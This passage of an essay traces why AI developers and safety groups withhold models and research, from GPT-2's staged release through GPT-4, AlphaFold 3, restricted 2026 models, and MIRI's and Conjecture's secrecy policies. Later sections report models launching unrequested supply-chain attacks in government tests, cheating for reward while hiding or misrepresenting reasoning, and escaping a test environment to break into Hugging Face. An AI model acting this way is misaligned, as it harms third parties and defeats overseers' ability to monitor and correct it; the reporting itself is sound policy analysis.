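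Zellers and colleagues then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from real ones, using 5,000 examples of each. A detector built from Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative. A Grover detector was about 90% accurate against a Grover generator of its own size, but less than 81% accurate against a larger one. They concluded that defenders would be helpless if developers kept strong generators private. Even so, they held back the largest versions of Grover at first and then gave them to researchers.

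OpenAI's later work weakens the claim that defenders need the generator itself. Its best detector used RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2 and isn't made for generating text. The detector had less than a quarter as many parameters as the full GPT-2 and still recognised about 95% of that model's text. Researchers need samples of a generator's text to train such a detector, and in May OpenAI had released about 250,000 from each version of GPT-2 while keeping the two largest models private. Publishing samples therefore gave defenders some of the benefit of a full release without releasing those models' weights.

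Samples of a model's output are of limited use to defenders, because an attacker can train the model further and change how it writes. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% accuracy after the company trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. To prepare for such changes, defenders need a model they can alter themselves. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay had slowed work on countermeasures more than replication.

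A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose one in every 100 posts on a website comes from a language model, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

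### How convincing the text was, and who misused it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced this person with an automatic filter and compared versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

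When OpenAI released the full model in November, it cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason. OpenAI was arguing from marginal risk, measured against a baseline it had raised itself by publishing the 774-million-parameter version in August. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than that version, but 0.84 points higher than the one released in May.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2. They trained copies of the model on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. The research did not show that anyone had attempted such misuse.

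OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing what they might do with GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing the programs they would need. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the first release. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it might miss activity by governments and skilled criminals. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

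The lack of visible misuse is what one would expect if GPT-2 was harmless and the delay unnecessary. But it is also what one would expect if the model was dangerous and the delay useful, because for six months would-be abusers could download only smaller versions. Suppose someone considers these two explanations equally likely at first, and puts the chance of seeing no misuse at 95% under the first and 80% under the second. After seeing none, they should believe the first with a probability of

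0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The figures are invented, but any pair of similar percentages would leave the person almost as undecided as before.

OpenAI reported its finding on the same day it released the full model, so the finding doesn't cover any later misuse, which would be better evidence. The Brown replica had been public for about two months by then, which is some evidence that a model of this size did no immediate, obvious damage.

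### A false alarm or a rehearsal

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), conceded that the critics were right about GPT-2, calling the concern about releasing its weights "misplaced" in retrospect. But he also credited that concern with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. Altman has reason to present the episode as a useful lesson, since OpenAI still cites iterative deployment to defend its releases.

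After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, machine learning researchers joked about having made breakthroughs that were too dangerous to share. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt to design a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need many past examples of handling risky work before anyone built much more powerful AI, and that OpenAI was creating one. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group of organisations that included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay had achieved little because the model was so easy to reproduce, but that it might set a useful precedent.

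Many academics judged OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself, and they had gone without the model because of it. When the danger failed to appear, they remembered a false alarm. Safety researchers were more interested in a procedure for later models, and practicing it can be useful even if nothing goes wrong. It does harm, however, if people who remember a false alarm pay less attention to the next warning.

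The usefulness of the rehearsal also depends on how closely later cases resemble it. Other developers can reuse the model-sharing contract and repeat the partner studies. The speed of replication is a poorer guide, because training a model of GPT-2's size cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019, a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading model today. A rival company can still cut short a delay by building its own copy, but two students no longer can.

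## GPT-4 and after: safety reasons and commercial reasons for withholding

OpenAI gave only safety reasons for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to sell. By the time it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it had paying customers, several large rivals and billions of dollars from Microsoft. Secrecy could now protect its income as well as the public, which made it much harder for outsiders to tell why the company was withholding something.

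### What OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but has only a few lines on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human feedback. The company left out the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, how it assembled the training data, and the training method.

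OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details. It didn't explain which reason applied to which omission. The choice of hardware, for example, would interest a competitor far more than a criminal. OpenAI planned to give further details to some outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

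The company was more forthcoming about results. It reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and that it had predicted the model's final error from much smaller models with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the error in predicting the next token, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller models. Those models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI's graph sets GPT-4's computing at 1, so readers can see that the method worked without learning how much computing the model took. A laboratory that mainly feared speeding up AI might have kept this result back, because it tells rivals that they can estimate part of the gain from a larger model before paying for it. Similar formulas were already public, so the extra help was probably small.

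Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker in interviews. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI withheld details mainly for competitive reasons, to keep rivals from quickly copying its achievement. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). People rarely invent unflattering motives for themselves, so his ranking is good evidence of why OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4.

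Sutskever expected safety to become more important as it got easier to do great harm with AI models. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness at its founding, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That forecast did not hold even at OpenAI, which published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025.

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, suspected a further motive. He pointed out in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) that hiding the training data made it harder to sue OpenAI for using other people's work. Artists had sued Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that people could search for their own pictures. Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was a reason for the secrecy. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the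 same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material. That doesn't show that it did, but OpenAI may have had reasons for secrecy beyond the two it gave.

### How researchers reacted

Many researchers objected to OpenAI presenting the document as science. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer science professor at Arizona State University, said in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that "technical report" was a misleading name for something with no technical details. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said she could not rely on results she was unable to verify. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that papers about undisclosed models were replacing science with press releases.

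Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech rejected the safety reason. He thought others with enough money could do what OpenAI was doing, and that OpenAI was "just protecting their place in the market". William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business may keep its methods from competitors but thought OpenAI was setting a bad precedent.

Other critics argued that the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused OpenAI of ignoring the most basic ways to reduce risk. Schmidt said that people who don't know what a model learned from can't predict where it will fail. He compared such a model to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever conceded to Vincent that people would learn more about a model if more of them studied it, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose.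 But access to a finished model would not reveal its training data.

Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the 2019 analysis of openness and prudence, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about power becoming concentrated in a few companies. She wanted independent bodies to help decide what companies release.

OpenAI asked some outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) reports that one of them, the weapons proliferation researcher Lauren Kahn, did not find the model especially threatening as a source of help with weapons. She found its detailed, step-by-step answers slightly novel but not alarming. This is one expert's impression, since nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information. Her view is consistent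 with Sutskever's statement that safety was not yet the main reason for secrecy.

### Paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI first gave both business and safety reasons for withholding a model's weights in June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) explained that selling access would pay for its research, that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and that it could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer.

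OpenAI had to approve each application before a customer could offer it to the public. It asked who would use the application and how freely they could generate text, and it promised to end access for spam, harassment or astroturfing. These controls addressed the misuse OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out the irony that a company once too worried to release a text generator was now selling one.

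The contrast is less damning than it seems, because a developer can supervise how people use a hosted service but not how they use a model they have downloaded. But OpenAI's point about the cost of running GPT-3 only explains why a service is useful, not why the few organisations that could have run the model shouldn't have had the weights. The same approval process blocked spammers and brought in paying customers, so we can't infer much from it about which purpose mattered more to OpenAI.

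Researchers could also apply for access, but OpenAI admitted very few at first and soon had tens of thousands of applicants. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation. By contrast, in September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. A forum question about that deal, *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial*, raised the possibility that advertising a commercial success would encourage competitors to train large models too. If so, a company that keeps its weights private can still speed up the race by showing how much money its model makes.

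### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

In 2021 Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) without any code. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. Scientists could use it only on DeepMind's website, for non-commercial work, and at first for no more than ten predictions a day.

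Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. He and nine other scientists protested in a letter to the journal, quoted at length in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). They objected that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, because the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but the scientists estimated that turning it into working software would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to an opinion article in Undark.

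*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal considers many factors when it decides whether authors must share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She didn't say what danger the AlphaFold 3 code posed. DeepMind said the website balanced access for research against the company's commercial interests. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, according to a *Nature* news report excerpted on Human Progress.

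DeepMind changed course within days. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its research leaders, promised that academics would be able to download the model within six months. The company released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use. Scientists had to apply for the weights, and Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, put the wait for approval at two or three days.

Biosecurity was probably not the main reason for withholding the code. After a protest, DeepMind promised to release it, and neither DeepMind nor *Nature* cited any new finding that the danger had passed. The remaining restrictions are harder to interpret, because checking who receives the weights could keep them from someone who wants to design a toxin but also keeps them from a drug company that competes with Isomorphic.

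A commenter on Retraction Watch's article would rather have companies publish important work with restrictions than keep it to themselves. If journals insist on code, some companies may stop submitting papers. *Nature* could reasonably publish some work without code for that reason, but then it should apply the same rule to everyone. The letter's signatories suspected that the journal had made an exception for a famous company.

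### Google DeepMind's vetting of papers

By 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back some papers altogether. That April, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal vetting, citing interviews with current and former researchers. The company imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers that it considered strategic, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. It was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

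A six-month delay gives a company time to put a method into its products before rivals can read about it. The delay would also make sense as a safety measure if someone used the time to repair the flaw a paper describes, as in computer security. But suppressing findings about Gemini's weaknesses would make its users less safe, because they need to know about them. The interviewees were anonymous and may have been disappointed authors, though a policy of protecting a commercial lead is hardly surprising from a company in DeepMind's position.

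Vetting is also harder to protest than the omission of AlphaFold 3's code. Scientists could complain about that omission because they could read the paper. If a company never releases a paper, the people who would have objected may not know it exists.

### The restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both limited new models to selected users, a trend covered in a TIME article that the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg summarised. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to US government agencies and private companies, which used it to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a computer security model, and GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. Rosalind was much better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry, biology and designing experiments, and only organisations with strict internal controls could use it.

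OpenAI's spokesperson said restricting access let the company give vetted users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk. That is a general argument for restricted access, and TIME found it unclear why OpenAI had applied it to Rosalind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought the leading developers were sincerely worried about what their models could do. He also noted that attack and defence look alike in computer security, as do ordinary biology and work on a biological weapon, so a filter that stops criminals may also stop researchers.

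James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, thought the danger was easier to measure in hacking than in biology. A tester can check whether a model breaks into an existing system, but making a biological weapon takes many slow steps. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added that hackers attack computers all the time, but that there is no comparable record of biological attacks for estimating the risk. OpenAI therefore had a weaker basis for restricting Rosalind than Anthropic did for restricting Mythos, though the worst outcome in biology could be much more serious.

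Independent evidence about Mythos mostly concerns its general ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was about the longest task length METR could measure reliably. The result supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but it doesn't measure how much damage hackers could do with the model.

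GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a better-documented case. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety rules, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities.

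The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's hacking filters switched off. In a simulated network, the model sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install), although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result supports OpenAI's decision not to offer the unfiltered model widely, but it doesn't show how well the filters work or how often real networks would have stopped the attack.

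Batalis pointed out that when a model is restricted, foreign scientists may lose out, because it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. Diggans found it frustrating that chatbots refuse questions such as which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, but he thought the refusals were right. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, was by now US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation. He compared the situation to letting companies decide how much poison they may put in drinking water.

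The restrictions may also fail to keep everyone out, or may not last long. Some unauthorised users had reportedly already gained access to Mythos. Epoch AI estimated that open models had usually trailed closed ones by three to seven months, which would put an open equivalent of the April models between July and November 2026. But some developers of open models train them partly on the output of leading closed models, and restricting that output could slow those developers down. A delay would give the public more time to prepare, and Anthropic and OpenAI more time without cheap competition.

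### Employees who fear the unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers who knew the models well feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

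Mills's sources gave technical reasons for their alarm. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include evading safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

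The report doesn't include the share of employees who hold these views, and outsiders can't inspect the models. Critics of GPT-2 suspected that a warning about a dangerous model was also an advertisement for it, and the same suspicion could apply here. Publicity is an unlikely motive for the people Mills interviewed, because they accused their own executives of misplaced priorities and some wanted to end the work that pays them. Their companies may still benefit from a reputation for astonishing models.

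OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

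Anthropic is right that withholding a model deals with only part of the danger. It keeps criminals from becoming customers, but thieves can still steal the weights, and the model can still escape during testing. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models, both unreleased at the time, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (International Business Times UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

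A company can also use an internal model to do AI research and build the next one sooner. Withholding the model from customers then does not address the worry that dangerous AI will arrive too fast, and it may give the company an advantage that nobody else can buy. Mills reports that some people in the debate favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders limited products for business or science.

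### Five tests of motive

A company may withhold a dangerous model purely for profit, or a harmless one out of sincere fear, so its motive doesn't settle whether the restriction is right. The motive does help predict what the company will do when safety and profit conflict. Outsiders can look for it by asking five questions:

1. Did the company state the reason beforehand, when it did not yet know what acting on it would cost?
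2. Did it let outsiders examine evidence of the danger?
3. Did withholding cost it money?
4. Did the restriction end when the risk had been dealt with?
5. Was the part it restricted the dangerous part?

| What the company restricted | Stated beforehand | Evidence for outsiders | Cost money | Ended with the risk | Matched the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights | In general terms | Some | No | No | Yes |
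| GPT-4's size, data and methods | In general terms | Very little | No | No | Doubtful |
| AlphaFold 3's code and weights | No | No details given | Probably not | No, after a protest | Unclear |
| DeepMind's strategic papers | No | None | Probably not | No, after a fixed delay | Often not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Some | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
| GPT-Rosalind | Unclear | Very little | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
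| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Yes | Yes | Probably | Too early to tell | Yes |

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, which makes its safety reasons for secrecy about GPT-3 and GPT-4 somewhat more credible. But the prediction was vague enough to justify withholding almost anything. For Astra, the company had defined levels of danger in advance and announced, before the model was on sale, that it might reach the highest one. For AlphaFold 3, the journal's editor gave the biosecurity reason after scientists had complained.

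Lost revenue is a weak guide to why a company withholds a model. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and GPT-4 without releasing the models themselves, so withholding them is not evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably gave up sales by restricting Mythos and Rosalind, but selected customers may pay well, and a company short of computing power loses little by turning others away. Delaying the training of a new model is a more convincing sacrifice because it slows the company's own progress. Anthropic did not tell Axios how long its delay lasted, so outsiders can't judge how much it gave up.

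GPT-2 is the only model in this history whose developer clearly lifted a restriction because the feared harm had not appeared. OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-4's training details. In May 2024, fourteen months after the launch, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, still gave the company a zero on whether it had revealed the size of GPT-4's training data. If open models catch up with Mythos and Rosalind, restricting the old versions will do little to prevent misuse, and a company that still restricts them will need another reason.

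The restriction on Astra closely fits the stated danger, since OpenAI withheld the hacking abilities and sold the rest. Withholding GPT-4's methods did little to prevent misuse, because a criminal could buy access to the model without knowing how OpenAI had made it. It did make the model harder to copy. A company protecting its market would want that, but advocates of capabilities caution also recommend it, so this test can't separate commercial from safety motives for keeping methods secret. Sutskever's interviews show OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-4's methods more clearly than any of the five tests.

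There is no comparable admission for Mythos or Rosalind, and their developers' motives remain uncertain. Wildeford's belief that the companies were sincere is plausible, particularly for Mythos, but restricting these models also kept rivals from learning from their output. The purely internal models that Axios described are even harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what they can do, what the company earns by using them itself, or what it would take for it to release them.

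## Secret research in safety organisations and criticism of the information-hazard label

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its results private. Companies that withhold research usually have a product to protect, but MIRI had almost nothing to sell. It relied on donations and expected secrecy to make fundraising harder. Commercial motives therefore explain much less of MIRI's secrecy than of OpenAI's, which makes MIRI a good case for studying the benefits and drawbacks of withholding research to avoid advancing AI capabilities.

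### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote in *2018 Update* that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous work.

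Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but within a few years he concluded that such an AI would not automatically be good. MIRI then worked mainly on theory. Soares described its aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but is now manageable for a good student. In 2017 MIRI also began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped to find a method that produced systems people could understand from the start.

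Soares gave several reasons for keeping this work private. MIRI believed it had little time, and explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders would take some of it. He compared MIRI's research to the laboratory journals of Michael Faraday, who had good intuitions about electromagnetism but could not express them formally. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes into a few equations. Soares thought most AI researchers would lose little by waiting for MIRI to formalise its ideas, just as most scientists had lost little by waiting for Maxwell's equations.

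Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about safety might help someone build more powerful AI, and some reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. Researchers said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea immediately and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence is researchers' impressions of their own thinking, and Soares did not show that the closed retreats produced better results.

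The remaining reason was that MIRI's discoveries might help people build more powerful AI, and Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain when this would happen. Computers round numbers, so small errors build up during a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of them by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For numbers that are not negative, the rule for square roots is:

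√[a, b] = [√a, √b]

Soares wrote that MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This calculation takes more work than an ordinary square root and adds only a guarantee about the size of the error, so publishing the discovery of interval arithmetic would not risk speeding up AI.

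Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, although the theory alone is not enough to build a system that recognises cats in photographs, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to build controllable AI might similarly inspire more powerful systems years later, in ways its discoverers could not foresee.

Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, so he favoured long delays. He accepted that the danger was smaller if existing methods were close to producing human-level AI, because a new theory would have little time to influence anyone. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close human-level AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near. The advances since then have come mostly from larger models and better training within the methods MIRI wanted to replace.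 This suggests that publishing would have sped up AI very little, although nobody outside MIRI can check what it found.

Soares listed considerable drawbacks to secrecy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere. Outside researchers working on the same problems could not build on MIRI's insights. Donors would have less evidence that the work deserved their money, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. Soares planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other researchers, but he expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full. MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier because it had needed money more urgently and had put more effort into winning people over.

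The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, joined MIRI in 2019 on the understanding that his research would be public by default, because he thought it important to work with both the safety community and the rest of machine learning.

### Failure and a change of course

Two years later MIRI gave up on the private research it had been most excited about. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed private, and MIRI warned readers that its published work was unrepresentative.

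Donors still supported MIRI, which had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. MIRI decided against a formal fundraiser because its plans were unsettled. Secrecy was therefore financially bearable, at least for an organisation whose main funders already trusted it, but a new group with no reputation could hardly count on the same support.

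When the policy began, Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to try this, if only to generate data about the consequences. The data are hard to interpret, because ambitious theoretical projects often fail in public too, and MIRI did not blame secrecy for this failure. But outside critics might have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner, or at least helped Soares decide which of his three explanations was right. Because the details stayed private, other researchers could not learn from the attempt, and someone may spend years repeating it.

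In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, but after the release of ChatGPT politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It would therefore campaign for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One member of MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained its greater strength. Bourgon's plan depended on explaining MIRI's views to as many people as possible, whereas in 2018 Soares had left outreach to others so that MIRI could concentrate on research in private.

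### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, adopted a more detailed policy in 2022. Its chief executive was Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up progress towards human-level AI and sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
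|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another safety organisation | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. Any employee could ask to start a project in secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Employees also had to keep quiet about some things that were already published. If Conjecture used a published technique to train networks faster, they could not mention it outside the company, because Conjecture's interest might draw attention to the technique. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including a senior manager, would lose their job. Leahy would judge whether the leak was deliberate unless he was the suspect.

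Conjecture restricted secrets to small groups because of a simple calculation. If each of 30 people has a probability p of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is:

p³⁰

This comes to 74% for p = 99%, 21% for p = 95%, and 4% for p = 90%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why even a trustworthy staff can't safely know everything.

Everyone on a project must agree before work is released, so one overcautious person can keep a harmless result private. Bostrom and colleagues had warned of this problem with any rule that gives everyone a veto. A reader of the policy also complained that consensus decisions are slow and that a busy coordinator could hold up a team for months.

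MIRI's researchers had said that secrecy let them think more freely, but Conjecture recognised that it could also make people lonely. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another and often talked about work. Two colleagues volunteered as confidants for anyone who preferred not to take a concern to the company's leaders. Conjecture said it should generally avoid hiring people who found it hard to keep secrets.

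Another reader pointed out that the policy describes a procedure but gives little guidance on which ideas are dangerous. It gives five examples and otherwise requires employees to start any technical project in secret if it could "conceivably" advance capabilities, a test that most useful research on how models learn would meet.

### Vanessa Kosoy's call for a shared policy

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, asked in September 2020 for common rules on publishing. She wrote that some safety organisations might already have policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She wanted the community to agree on criteria for publishing, on whom to ask for advice, and on what to do with a result too dangerous to publish. The rules would be voluntary, but researchers who promised to follow them might be trusted with other people's unpublished work.

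One reply proposed a rule. Suppose that a result adds an amount a to safety and c to capabilities, while the rest of the world's future research will add A and C. A researcher should publish if:

a / c > A / C

If the world produces 1 unit of safety research for every 20 units of capabilities research, a paper that adds 1 unit of safety and 10 of capabilities passes the test. Publishing it slightly improves the odds that safety will be ready first, even though it mostly advances capabilities.

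Kosoy found two problems with this. First, a researcher whose papers usually have a much better ratio should also compare a doubtful result with her own future work, since publishing it uses up time in which she could produce something better. Second, if the field is heading for disaster on average, even a result with an average ratio does harm, because it leaves less time for a lucky breakthrough. In practice, the larger problem is that nobody can measure any of these quantities.

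In another reply, a commenter warned that attempts at secrecy attract attention. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Some of the supposedly secret material had already appeared in a students' encyclopedia, and the lawsuit convinced many readers that Morland had got at least part of it right. The commenter suggested that researchers could publish a mildly worrying result without publicising it, so that few people would notice.

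The sharpest disagreement was over who should write the rules. A commenter said the wider machine learning community should take part, since the rules would affect its work. Kosoy answered that she was mostly uninterested in its input. She believed most of the community's work was actively harmful, and she wanted to withhold results from machine learning researchers more than from the general public. Few academics would cooperate with a policy written on that basis. But her answer follows from the premise that faster progress is the main danger, because those who work on AI are best able to speed it up.

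The discussion did not produce a common policy. Kosoy later gave Conjecture feedback on its rules. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules so that they could talk to each other more freely.

### A label that stretches

Bostrom's definition covers any true information that may cause harm, whoever suffers it, and his list includes an "embarrassment hazard". A group could therefore call a failed experiment an information hazard without misusing the term. Conjecture evidently saw this problem, since its policy explicitly excludes public relations and the company's reputation. But an outsider who hears only that a result is hazardous can't tell whether the group makes the same exclusion.

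People have also applied the label to ordinary criticism. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Ben Pace, who helped run the forum LessWrong, described being asked in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, whether he should delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Presumably the worry was that readers would stop trusting official advice in an emergency. That could do harm, but an agency that is making mistakes at such a time also needs critics.

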